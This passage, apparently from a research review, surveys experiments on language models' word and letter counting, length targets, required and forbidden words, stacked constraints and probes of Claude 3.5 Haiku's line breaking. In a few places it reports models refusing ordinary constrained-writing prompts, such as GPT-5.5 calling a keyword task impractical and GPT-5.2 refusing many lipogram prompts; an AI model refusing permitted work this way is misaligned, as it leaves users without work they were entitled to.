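The two benchmarks also count words differently. Zhan and colleagues split texts at spaces, while LIFEBench uses a pattern that matches unbroken runs of unaccented letters, digits and apostrophes. According to its description, the pattern includes hyphenated words, but it contains no hyphen and so splits them. The table gives word counts under both rules, with LIFEBench's pattern run in Python.

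| Text | Split at spaces | LIFEBench's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| It's a well-known fact | 4 | 5 |
| Plants make food – from light | 6 | 5 |
| ## Photosynthesis | 2 | 1 |
| The café on the corner | 5 | 4 |

Splitting text at spaces counts a free-standing dash as a word, and does the same with the "##" that marks a heading. LIFEBench's pattern ignores both, but it also skips "café" because of the accent. Under either rule, a model can fail even if it follows the instruction as most readers would understand it.

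Missing the target by one word affects a length score mainly in short texts. One extra word lowers the score from 100 to 88 when the target is 16 words, and to 99.8 when the target is 1,000.

The score also depends on whether the checker counts headings and introductions. WISE counts everything the model shows. In a LIFEBench side test, models had to write in a formatting language (Markdown, HTML or LaTeX), and Zhang and colleagues removed the formatting commands before counting. IFEval's loose scoring can drop whole lines. A correct 100-word answer with a six-word heading above it would fail in WISE but could pass under a loose rule.

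Two published length scores are comparable only if they match on the points below or someone has measured the effect of the differences.

- The unit of length and the rule for hyphens, symbols and numbers
- The part of the output that the checker reads
- The full wording of the instruction
- The target lengths and the weight of each in the average
- The measure, such as exact matches, a permitted range or a closeness score with its formula
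- The exact model version, its reasoning setting and its output limit
- The number of answers per prompt and the treatment of refusals and empty outputs

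## Experiments on counting letters and items in a given text

In 2024, many language models failed to count the three r's in "strawberry". Questions like this test counting separately from writing, because the text is already complete and the model only has to report a number, without planning a sentence or deciding where to stop.

A common explanation for miscounted letters is that models receive text as tokens rather than individual letters. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry", according to Fu and colleagues, so to count the r's, the model must have learned that these tokens contain zero, one and two of them. Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*, argue that this design makes letters hard to count. They asked GPT-4o for the number of r's in each of 7,790 English words, and it was wrong for 15.25% of them. After fine-tuning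 on the r counts of other words, it was wrong for 0.74%.

Conde and colleagues suggest that the model learned how many r's each token contains. However, the same training also cut errors in counting m's from 11.77% to 1.60%, although r counts contain no information about m's. GPT-4o must already have encoded a good deal of information about which tokens contain an "m", and the training helped it use this information. Errors in counting a's barely changed, from 12.98% to 12.62%.

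### Giving each letter its own token

In *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, Zhang, Cao and You (2024) changed the tokens while keeping the letters the same. They generated 1,000 random strings of a's and b's in each of three length ranges and wrote every string in four formats. Tokenizers usually merge plain letters into groups of two to four. Spaces or commas between the letters break up these groups but often merge with the letters themselves. Using both quotation marks and commas gives each letter its own token.

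GPT-4o mini counted the letters either directly or in steps, writing the running count after each letter as prompted. The table shows how often it counted the a's correctly.

| Format | 10–20 letters, direct | 10–20 letters, in steps | 30–40 letters, direct | 30–40 letters, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abaab | 30.1% | 45.7% | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| a b a a b | 46.2% | 58.4% | 7.5% | 10.9% |
| a, b, a, a, b | 56.0% | 55.4% | 10.2% | 28.1% |
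| "a", "b", "a", "a", "b" | 50.7% | 96.8% | 7.9% | 56.1% |

When the model counted in steps, the change in format raised its accuracy on the longest strings from 2.0% to 56.1%. When it counted the a's in these strings directly, its accuracy never exceeded 10.2%, so making the letters clear helped little when the model had to count them all at once. On the shortest strings, commas nearly doubled the accuracy of direct answers.

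Counting in steps requires the model to go through the string letter by letter. If it has not learned that the token "abaa" contains three a's, it miscounts that token and carries the error into the total. On plain strings of 30 to 40 letters, all the errors were undercounts, as expected if the model missed letters inside tokens. Writing out the steps lowered accuracy on these strings from 6.4% to 2.0%.

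Separators may affect counting in ways other than changing the tokens. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet counted in steps, it got 50.6% of the longest plain strings right, 91.4% with commas, and 87.3% with quotation marks and commas. If only separate tokens mattered, the format with both quotation marks and commas should have scored highest. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the extra tokens in that format made Claude's reasoning too long. Commas also turn a string into a list, which may be a more familiar counting task.

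### Counting letters in real words

Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, found no such benefit from splitting up ordinary words. They tested GPT-4o and eight open models with 7 to 16 billion parameters on 500 English words. When asked how often a given letter occurs in a word, GPT-4o was right 82.4% of the time and the open models between 27.2% and 60.8%. They then separated the letters with dashes, spaces or commas, altered the words in ten other ways, such as shuffling the letters, and fed words to the models as single-letter tokens. None of these changes reliably improved the scores, and some lowered them. Xu and Ma concluded that tokenization does not cause the failures.

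This conclusion is limited because most of the test words contained the requested letter only once. The letter always occurred at least once, and 1.22 times on average, so at least 78% of the words must have contained it exactly once. A program that always answered "1" would have beaten all eight open models. Many of their errors must therefore have come from words that required no adding, as when Llama 3 counted two a's in "confusable". Llama 3's score also ranged from 22.4% to 55.4% across six wordings of the question, so clearer letters may do little for a model this sensitive to phrasing.

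Models' unfamiliarity with text split into single-letter tokens could also have cancelled out any benefit from the split. Xu and Ma address this by showing that models can judge the sentiment of movie reviews spelled out letter by letter almost as well as that of normal reviews. This shows that the models can read such input, but it is a weaker test than counting because they can judge a review from a few words without reading every letter.

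Reasoning before answering raised GPT-4o's accuracy to nearly 100%. In Xu and Ma's example, Llama 3 corrected its answer for "confusable" after writing out the letters one by one and then counting the a's. Putting dashes between a word's letters in the prompt also spells it out, but this did not reliably help, so reasoning probably does more than spell out the word.

Fu and colleagues compared errors across 10,000 unaltered words. Eight models had to list the count of every letter in a word without reasoning first, and an answer with any wrong count was marked wrong. GPT-4o failed on 17% of the words, and four models with 7 to 11 billion parameters failed on 63% to 74%. The table shows how strongly errors correlated with five properties of a word, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship.

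| Property of the word | Correlation with errors, range over eight models |
|---|---|
| Frequency of the word | −0.05 to 0.02 |
| Average frequency of its tokens | −0.15 to −0.08 |
| Number of tokens | 0.14 to 0.30 |
| Number of letters | 0.40 to 0.59 |
| Number of letters minus number of different letters | 0.45 to 0.72 |

The last property measures repetition by subtracting the number of different letters in a word from its total number of letters. "Unbelievable" has 12 letters, 8 of them different, so its value is 4. Fu and colleagues also looked at letters that occur exactly twice in a word. The models miscounted these about equally often whether the two copies were in the same token or in different tokens. The models also rarely listed letters that a word does not contain. Fu and colleagues conclude that models can recognize letters but have trouble counting them.

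A model could produce much of this pattern by writing "1" for every letter it found, without counting. It would get every word without repeated letters right and every other word wrong. Fu and colleagues mention this possibility, and most of the wrong counts for repeated letters were too low, which is consistent with it. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that small Gemma and Qwen models mostly answered "1" whatever the correct count was. The correlation between errors and repeated letters is therefore good evidence that the errors don't come from a lack of letter knowledge, but weaker evidence that they come from adding incorrectly.

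### Why the results differ

The results of Fu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues conflict less than their conclusions do. Fu and colleagues tested only direct answers, while Zhang and colleagues found the largest effect of tokenization in step-by-step counting. On strings of 30 to 40 letters, the format changed GPT-4o mini's accuracy by 54 to 69 percentage points in step-by-step counting, depending on the letter, but by only 4 to 10 points in direct answers. On shorter strings, the format often affected direct answers too. Fu and colleagues may have found so little effect because they used real words. A model could learn the letters in "berry" from dictionaries, rhymes and spelling lessons in its training data, which probably contains little about the letters in "abaa".

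The studies also differ in how much counting they require. Most letters in ordinary words occur once or twice, while a random string of 40 a's and b's may contain 20 a's. A model that has imperfectly learned which letters its tokens contain has many more chances to make an error in the longer string.

Each method has a limitation. Zhang and colleagues compared the same letters in different formats, which rules out differences in difficulty between words but adds separators. Fu and colleagues left the words unchanged, but words with more tokens also tend to be longer and repeat more letters, so a correlation cannot cleanly separate the effects of these properties.

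Both teams found that models miscount common letters more often than rare ones. Fu and colleagues attribute this to repetition, since a common letter is more likely to occur several times in a word. Repetition cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues also found a difference in strings of 80 to 100 letters in which "z", "b", "r" and "e" were equally likely. With each letter in its own token, GPT-4o mini counted the z's correctly 61.6% of the time and the e's 51.9%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model's representation of a common letter contains more unrelated information, which makes the letter harder to pick out.

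### Letter tests in 2026

Newer models do much better on short words. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Several were nearly perfect at deciding whether a word contains a given letter. With four solved examples and without reasoning, the 2-, 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5 correctly stated the length of a word or random string 69.8%, 88.0% and 95.8% of the time.

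Long words remained difficult. Without reasoning or solved examples, accuracy fell from 97.7% for English words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. With reasoning, it fell from 100% to 75%. Larni and colleagues attribute the decline to tokenization, but words with more tokens also have more letters, and the researchers do not separate the two effects.

Their comparison of English words with random strings is more informative. The strings were as long as the words but took more tokens, with 1.9 letters per token instead of 3.2. Of 197 comparisons across all tasks, 25 showed a statistically significant difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of those. The opposite would be expected if splitting a word into more tokens made letter tasks harder. Larni and colleagues infer that letters are easier to identify when each token contains fewer of them, which agrees with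 the experiments on separators.

Tokenization matters less when the items are whole words. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven models counted lists of random strings more accurately than lists of common words, even though the strings had about four times as many tokens per item. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) reports that tokenization explained none of the errors when small models counted a repeated word.

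### Exact counts up to a threshold

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, removed spelling from the task almost entirely. They showed models a sequence such as "a, a, a, a" and asked for the number of a's. The sequence started at one item and grew by one each time, and only the exact number counted as correct. They tested 205 models without tools, and tested those that could either reason or answer directly in both modes, for 296 measurements.

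Most models make an isolated mistake long before they lose the ability to count, so Dai and Fan did not use the first error as the limit. They looked for the length *k* that best divides the record into a mostly correct part and a mostly wrong part. Suppose a model has answered *n* lengths, with *c*₁ correct answers up to length *k* and *c*₂ after it. The accuracies of the two parts are *p*₁ = *c*₁/*k* and *p*₂ = *c*₂/(*n* − *k*), and the fit of the division is

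*c*₁ ln *p*₁ + (*k* − *c*₁) ln(1 − *p*₁) + *c*₂ ln *p*₂ + (*n* − *k* − *c*₂) ln(1 − *p*₂)

The threshold is the *k* with the highest value, provided that *p*₁ is above one half and *p*₂ is below one half. If a model otherwise counts correctly up to 300 items, a single error at 40 items barely changes the sum.

The models whose thresholds the test could determine lost count at a median of 50 items and at most 627. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had a threshold of 317, and five repetitions gave thresholds of 328 to 341. In repeated tests, its accuracy fell abruptly, from 80% to 20% between about 313 and 345 items. For some other models, single tests differed by 20% to 30%, so small gaps between models mean little.

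| Model | Threshold, reasoning off | Threshold, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| GPT-5.5 | 105 | 96 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12 | At least 70 |

Newer models do not always count further. Claude Opus 4.6's threshold was more than three times that of Claude Opus 5. The median threshold, however, rose from 35 items for models released in 2023 to 56 for those released in 2026, although the 2023 group had only four models.

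Some wrong answers missed by a few items, but many were round numbers or differed from the correct count by a round amount. With reasoning on, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash gave an answer exactly 100 too low in 32 of its 47 errors beyond the threshold. It made the same mistake when it had to write the number in words or as separate digits, so the error arose before the model wrote its final answer, possibly in its reasoning.

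The threshold also depends on the items being counted and the separator between them. Claude Sonnet 5 could count 89 a's separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§). Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 370 to 42, while Gemini 3.7 Flash hardly changed, with 351 and 349. Dai and Fan tested 11 combinations of symbol and separator on 16 models. Differences between models accounted for 77% of the variation in thresholds (on a logarithmic scale), and the combination of symbol and separator on its own accounted for 6%. The number of tokens per item explained only about 1% of the variation within models. If models used a general counter that worked equally well on any item, their thresholds would not shift so much between combinations.

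In the 77 models that Dai and Fan could compare with reasoning on and off, the median change in the threshold was zero, while the median number of output tokens grew 224-fold. A model that writes "1 apple, 2 pears" can find its place in the list by looking for the pears, but it has no such marker in a row of identical a's. This may explain why the result seems to contradict the theory that written steps make counting easy.

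The visible reasoning supports this explanation. Models often copied the sequence or wrote a numbered list and then counted their copy, which could be longer or shorter than the original. In 125 of 697 incorrect traces, the list stopped at a round number. Tasks with distinguishable steps were much easier. Claude Sonnet 5 lost count at 89 items but could follow a chain of about 300 links in which each word pointed to another. It could also exactly copy a sequence of up to 448 identical items.

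### From counting to writing

These thresholds are further evidence that models miss word counts in very short texts for some reason other than being unable to count that high. GPT-4o mini could count 25 a's but wrote six words about photosynthesis instead of five. GPT-5.5, with reasoning off, could count 105 items but missed more than a third of Zhan and colleagues' targets of 5 to 12 words.

The thresholds also predict performance on longer texts poorly. OpenAI's o3-mini had a threshold of 37, below GPT-4o's 50, yet it had the best length scores in LIFEBench and could mark every 100 words accurately. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 nano had similar thresholds, 54 and 46, but the smaller model produced the exact length far more often in Xie and Lee's tests.

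The words in ordinary text differ from one another, so a model can number them in its reasoning without losing its place. A model that can count only so many identical items may therefore still be able to count the words in a longer text. Some tasks with varied items are harder, however. When Dai and Fan asked six open models to count one kind of item mixed with others, without reasoning, accuracy fell to between 10% and 48% at counts the same models could easily handle in a row of identical items. Counting the e's in a review is more like this mixed task than like counting all the words.

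Letter tests are most relevant to character limits. An 82-character sentence has about 15 words. If a model got each word's length right 97.7% of the time, the rate Larni and colleagues found for one-token words, and its errors were independent, it would get all 15 right about 70% of the time. It would still have to add the lengths and spaces correctly. Occasional errors in word length could therefore cause many near misses, even if the sentence planning were perfect.

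However, counting tests do not measure whether a model can plan ahead. A model that can count the words of any finished sentence may still write "On the soft sand lay an" when the next word must be "beach", which cannot follow "an".

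## Experiments on required words, forbidden words and many constraints at once

Including a few required words is one of the easiest hard constraints to meet. A model that has to include "soft", "beach" and "math" can use them in any order, anywhere in the text. If it has left out "math", it can add it in another clause or sentence. It doesn't have to plan ahead or count, and it can copy the words from the prompt without having learned their spelling. Most models could already do COLLIE's version of this task in 2023.

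CommonGen, a benchmark from 2020, was an early test of required words. Models were given three to five everyday words, such as "dog", "frisbee", "throw" and "catch", and had to write a sentence that used them all to describe an ordinary scene. The main purpose was to test common sense, since a sentence can include all four words and still be implausible, for example if the dog throws the frisbee.

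The task gets harder when the words must appear in a given order. If "soft" must come before "beach", a model that has written "beach" first can no longer correct the mistake. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) reports that in Ordered CommonGen, a 2025 version of the task, the best of 36 models followed the order only 75% of the time. Requiring a word to appear in an exact place or an exact number of times also makes the task harder, as the tests of sentence endings and of keywords used exactly once showed.

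### Hundreds of keywords

In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) tested much longer lists. They took 500 business terms from US companies' annual reports and asked 20 models to write a business report that included between 10 and 500 of them. Each model wrote five reports for every list length. The table gives the average percentage of required terms that six of the models included in their reports.

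| Model | 10 keywords | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 99.6 | 98.4 | 84.8 | 68.9 |
| o3, high reasoning effort | 100 | 99.6 | 98.2 | 97.8 | 62.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.0 | 98.8 | 95.4 | 74.0 | 48.9 |
| GPT-4o | 94.0 | 82.8 | 49.0 | 22.2 | 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 98.0 | 78.0 | 43.4 | 16.6 | 8.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 100 | 54.4 | 27.2 | 9.3 | 6.7 |

These are compliance rates for individual keywords, not whole reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed an average of 1.6 of 100 keywords, but if its misses were independent, only 20% of its reports would contain all 100.

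Claude 3.5 Haiku included about 39 of 50 keywords, 43 of 100, 42 of 250 and 43 of 500. Jaroslawicz and colleagues describe the pattern of the weakest models as exponential decay towards a floor, but a simpler description may be that the number of included keywords stays roughly constant. Claude 3.5 Haiku's response time also stayed between 9 and 12 seconds, so its reports probably did not get much longer. It may have written a report of its usual length each time, with as many keywords as fitted comfortably. Similarly, GPT-4o tended to write about 1,000 words in LIFEBench, even when the target was 8,192.

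The researchers distinguished omissions, where the word is missing altogether, from modifications, where the report contains a related form, such as "accountable" instead of "accountability". Omissions became much more common on long lists. With 500 keywords, Llama 4 Scout left out 35 words for every one it modified, and o3 left out about six. Many models also missed words near the end of the list more often than those near the beginning. This bias was strongest at around 150 to 200 keywords and weaker at 500, where models missed words throughout the list.

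Reasoning helped some models, but not consistently. With 250 keywords, it raised Claude Opus 4's score from 67.9% to 81.5% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 77.2% to 80.0%. With 500 keywords, Opus 4's score rose from 44.6% to 52.1%, while Sonnet 4's fell from 42.9% to 39.9%.

Newer models do far better. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, a May 2026 report by Arize, which sells monitoring software for AI, repeated the experiment and found that current models included all 500 keywords. With a larger vocabulary, GPT-5.5 included 99% of 5,000 keywords and Claude Opus 4.7 included only about half, while DeepSeek V4 Pro began to leave words out at about 750.

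Some failures on the longest lists had little to do with losing track of words. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output limit on reasoning and wrote almost no report. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and said the request was impractical. Claude Opus 4.7 refused some prompts because certain combinations of keywords, such as "anthrax" and "cyanide", set off a safety filter.

### Forbidden words and the game of Taboo

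Avoiding a word is a local constraint, so a model can follow it at every step by choosing a different word, and software can enforce it by blocking the word's tokens.

Models still use forbidden words when the only thing prohibiting them is an instruction in the prompt. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports that seven models avoided the forbidden keywords between 74.8% and 99.9% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest rate and Mixtral-8x7B, an older open model, had the lowest. Size alone did not help much, since Llama 3.3 70B scored 80.9% and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 82.2%.

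Such rates depend on how likely the model is to use the words in the first place. In the game of Taboo, a player describes a target word without using a set of forbidden words that would make the description easy. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, gave 194 Italian Taboo cards to two open models, Google's Gemma 3 4B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. When the prompt did not mention the forbidden words, only 25% to 34% of the descriptions avoided them and their related forms.

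The researchers then tried three ways of enforcing the rule:

- **Prompting.** The prompt listed the forbidden words and also ruled out words with the same root.
- **Blocking.** Software blocked matching tokens from the start, or let the model write freely and went back whenever it completed a forbidden word.
- **Steering.** The prompt did not mention the forbidden words. Instead, the researchers changed Gemma's internal activations to suppress the concepts associated with them.

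The table gives the percentage of descriptions that followed the rules.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | gpt-oss-20b, reasoning off | gpt-oss-20b, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 91.2 | 72.2 | 97.4 |
| Blocking from the start | 98.5 | 82.5 | 92.3 |
| Blocking completed words | 96.4 | 82.0 | 87.1 |
| Steering | 55.7 | not tested | not tested |

Reasoning raised gpt-oss-20b's compliance by 25 points under prompting. With reasoning on, the model used related forms of forbidden words but never the exact words. Its errors without reasoning therefore don't show that it was unable to recognize the words or find alternatives.

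Blocking did not reach 100% mainly because the models sometimes used the target word, which also loses the game. The prompt did not tell them to avoid it, and the software did not block it. Blocking from the start also removed many harmless words. One card forbade the phrase "per la miseria", which contains the Italian words for "for" and "the", so the software blocked 2,171 tokens, including common prepositions and articles.

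The researchers also tested whether people could guess the target word from the descriptions. People guessed it from 23.4% of the descriptions written with prompting, 31.0% of those written with steering and 38.1% of those written with blocking. They guessed 85% of the words that other people had described in carefully prepared text. Prompting thus produced many descriptions that followed the rules but did not help anyone guess the word.

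The differences between methods are less certain. The percentages correspond to only about 64, 29 and 63 guesses, so the advantage of blocking over prompting could be due to chance. Some of that advantage could also come from descriptions that gave away the target word.

### Rewriting a novel without the letter "e"

A lipogram is a text that avoids a particular letter. Writing one is harder than avoiding a single word because the constraint rules out much of the vocabulary, and the model has to identify which tokens contain the letter. Balasubramanian, Gokulakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Gatsby without the 'E'*, used language models to rewrite F. Scott Fitzgerald's *The Great Gatsby* without the letter "e", which appears in about 38% of the novel's words.

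Their first prompt was "Rewrite the text without using the letter e." The models often deleted the letter from words instead of choosing other words. Deleting every e turns the novel's opening into "In my youngr and mor vulnrabl yars". A checker that only looks for e's would accept this. They then revised the prompt to ask the models to avoid words containing the letter and to preserve the meaning.

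The final text contained no e's because the software blocked every token with an "e" in it, so this result does not measure how well the models followed the prompt. The software then compared several candidates and kept the one closest in meaning to the original. With Llama 3 8B, the result had about as many grammatical errors as Fitzgerald's text. Its average similarity to the original was 0.71, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Deleting every "e" from the original scored 0.61.

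Rewritten text can score high on grammar and still lose part of the original's meaning, as the opening sentence shows. Fitzgerald's narrator remembers a piece of advice from his father that he has been thinking about ever since. Llama 3's version is fluent, but it replaces that particular piece of advice with a father who has always had a lot of wisdom to pass on to his son.

Rarer letters were much easier to avoid. Balasubramanian and colleagues found little loss of meaning when they excluded letters that account for up to 3.6% of English text, roughly the frequency of "u". Beyond that, similarity to the original fell steadily as they excluded more of the alphabet.

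Vasileva tested lipograms, texts that avoid a given letter, without blocking any tokens. The forbidden letters were between the fifth and fifteenth most common in English. When this was the only constraint, 15 models from 2024 to 2026 complied 47% of the time on average. Of GPT-5.2's 493 failures, 443 were refusals whose explanations contained the forbidden letter. Llama 3.1 405B never refused, and all 511 of its failures were attempts that used the letter.

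In 71% of failed attempts, the forbidden letter first appeared in the opening fifth of the answer. Vasileva concludes that models either use the letter almost immediately or avoid it throughout. But the first violation would tend to come early even if the risk were the same for every word.

### ChatGPT and the em dash

Forbidding a punctuation mark caused similar problems in ChatGPT, whose users complained that it kept using em dashes (—) after they had told it to stop. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT now followed this instruction if users put it in their custom instructions, which apply to all their conversations.

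Avoiding an em dash requires no counting or knowledge of spelling, and almost no planning, since a comma, a colon or a full stop can usually replace it. A strong habit from training is a more plausible cause of failure. Altman did not give a compliance rate or explain what had changed, so his announcement is weak evidence of how reliable the fix was.

### What to expect from several constraints

Multiplying success rates, as in the comparison of single and combined rules on CTGBench, also gives a baseline for longer lists of constraints. If a model meets each constraint 95% of the time and its failures are independent, it will meet all five constraints in a list 77% of the time (0.95⁵) and all ten 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A fall from 95% on single constraints to 60% on ten at once is not evidence that the constraints interfere with each other.

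Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, tested whether adding instructions lowers the rate at which a model follows all of them by more than the success rates for the separate instructions predict. They added one to ten compatible instructions, such as keywords, length limits and punctuation rules, to 216 writing tasks. With ten instructions, multiplying the success rates for each instruction on its own gave a prediction that was off by 34 percentage points on average. Using each instruction's success rate when given alongside nine others reduced the error to 2 points.

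The measured drops are therefore larger than the simple baseline, because each instruction becomes harder to follow when others are present. After adjusting for this effect, failures are close to independent.

Results also depend on the checker. In one comparison, a program counted 21.3% of answers as following all ten instructions, while GPT-4o, acting as a judge, counted 65.7%. A study that relied on such a judge would have missed most of the fall in compliance.

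### Thirty-six kinds of constraint

Vasileva tested 15 models on prompts with 1 to 12 constraints, drawn from 36 kinds. Programs checked every answer and excluded combinations of constraints they could detect as impossible. With eight constraints, the models met 40.7% of the constraints on average, but met all eight only 5.7% of the time. For 12 of the 15 models, the chance of meeting every constraint fell below 50% at three constraints or fewer.

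GPT-5.5 did best. It met a single constraint 98.4% of the time, so the simple baseline predicts that it would meet seven together 89% of the time, but its actual rate was below 50%. Its average success rate per constraint fell to 83.8% at seven constraints and 53.0% at twelve.

Vasileva also measured whether pairs of constraints tended to fail together. The average correlation was only 0.067, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always fail together. The strongest correlations were between constraints that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, an answer with the wrong number of sentences fails an exact sentence count and usually also fails a rule that the sentences' first letters spell a given word.

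Adding more constraints lowered the pass rate much more for some kinds of constraint than for others. The table gives average pass rates for the 15 models.

| Constraint | Alone | Average over all prompts, with 1 to 12 constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a given word | 98% | 90% |
| Include given words | 98% | 80% |
| Avoid a given letter | 47% | 51% |
| Write an exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
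| First letters of sentences spell a word | 99% | 50% |
| First letters of sentences' last words spell a word | 39% | 20% |
| Sentence lengths form a palindrome | 42% | 14% |

The two spelling rules both require the right number of sentences and words that start with particular letters. Models passed 99% of the time when those words opened the sentences, but 39% when they closed them. This matches GPT-4's results with first and last words on COLLIE and is further evidence that models have trouble preparing for a required ending. Familiarity could also contribute to the gap, because ordinary acrostics are much more common than ones made from last words.

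In the palindrome rule, the sentences' word counts must read the same in both directions. Seven sentences of 5, 8, 6, 9, 6, 8 and 5 words would pass. A model can do this without planning the whole text, by writing the first four sentences freely and then matching the lengths of the third, second and first, in that order. A model that matched each length 75% of the time would get all three right 42% of the time. The difficulty could therefore come mostly from having to count accurately several times.

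Models can also pass without counting by repeating their earlier sentences in reverse order, which guarantees matching lengths. They did this in 19.4% of the passing answers. The shortcut accounted for 83.3% of Llama 3.1 405B's passing answers, but at most 8% of those from Claude models.

### Why each constraint gets harder

*Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) gives conflicts between instructions as one reason models follow them less reliably when there are many. Following one instruction can make another harder to follow, even if some text satisfies both. In a test of program code by Harada and colleagues, for example, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a maximum line length 99% of the time when this was the only instruction, but 20% of the time when there were five others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 97% to 2%. One of the other instructions required a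 copyright licence notice in the code, and long lines in this notice may have caused many of the failures.

Test conditions can also add to the fall. Most models in Vasileva's study had a limit of 4,096 output tokens, which a model could reach while still reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from tenth to second place when its limit increased to 16,384. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the satisfiable prompts they failed, and those refusals do not show what the models could have written.

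Adding rules can reduce accuracy even when the rules don't conflict. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) gave GPT-4o mini meaningless texts and lists of rules, each for replacing one word with another. Every word was a single token, so the model did not need to know its spelling, and the task required no sentence planning or counting. Accuracy still fell as the list grew. The model could apply about 37 or 38 rules with 95% accuracy, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing.

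These results come from one small, older model, but they show that finding and applying the right rule among many is a separate difficulty from planning, counting and tokenization. Kutomanov also describes a 2026 study by Mittal in which models had to follow formatting rules while doing another task. Compliance fell most, by up to 50%, for rules about the end of the answer, and hardly fell for prohibitions.

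The number of constraints alone is a poor measure of difficulty. GPT-5.5 could include nearly all of Arize's 5,000 keywords but failed more than half of Vasileva's prompts with seven constraints, although different output limits may explain part of the gap.

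## What happens inside the model when it counts or plans ahead

A model that writes six words instead of five may have miscounted, or it may have had the right count and failed to use it. The output looks the same either way, so researchers examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer.

### Probes, interventions and attribution graphs

A probe is a simple formula or classifier that researchers train to read one quantity from a model's activations. To test whether a model tracks its position in a line of text, they collect activations from many texts, record the true character count at each point, and train a probe to predict the count from the activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Its accuracy is often given as R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing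 the average.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, although the model needs no plan to continue the series.

To test whether the model uses the information, researchers intervene by changing some activations while it runs and checking whether the output changes. They can set the activations to zero (ablation), replace them with activations from another text (patching), or push them in a chosen direction (steering). If the output changes as predicted, the model depends on what those activations represent. A failed intervention is weaker evidence that the model doesn't use the information, because it may also store the same information elsewhere.

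An attribution graph is a diagram of the internal steps that led to a particular output. Single neurons usually respond to many unrelated things, so *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses a trained substitute for the model's feed-forward networks. The substitute has 30 million units called features, many of which respond to one recognizable concept, such as the word "rabbit". The graph shows how strongly each active feature contributed to other features and to the next token.

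The substitute only approximates the original model, so the researchers use a graph to form hypotheses, then test them by intervening in the original. They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from these successes.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines

Emails, program code and scanned articles often have a maximum line width. A model that continues such a text has to start a new line when the next word no longer fits. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic first published in October 2025, traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters without telling the model the width. By the third line, Haiku predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability.

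In the paper's main example, lines have at most 50 characters, and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so Haiku correctly starts a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which brings the line to 46 characters, and Haiku stays on the same line.

The attribution graph and later experiments suggest the following steps:

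1. Haiku adds up the lengths of the tokens. Its embedding of each token contains information about the token's length. In the first two layers, several attention heads estimate the character count from the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters per token. They then adjust the estimate if the tokens are longer or shorter than average.
2. It measures the line width. At each line break, a separate group of features represents the number of characters since the previous break.
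3. It compares the two numbers. Some attention heads respond most strongly when the count is slightly below the width. One such head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but several heads that respond at different distances give a precise estimate between them.
4. It checks whether the next word fits. Late layers combine the number of remaining characters with the length of the word that Haiku is about to write. If the word is too long, the line break becomes more probable.

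A linear probe on an early layer predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985. Classifier probes, one for each count from 1 to 150, had a root mean square error of 5 characters. This error is small compared with the range of counts, so it is compatible with the high R².

In Haiku, the average activations for the 150 counts form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. If the count only grew along a straight line, 150 distinguishable values would require either very large activations or very small gaps between neighbours, a problem that Shaffy and colleagues also found in their one-layer model.

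Interventions confirmed that Haiku uses this curve. Ablating the six-dimensional subspace made Haiku's predictions much worse where the next token was a line break, but had little effect elsewhere. In the aluminum example, the researchers replaced the activations for 42 characters with the average activations for other counts. Replacing them in only those six dimensions was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line.

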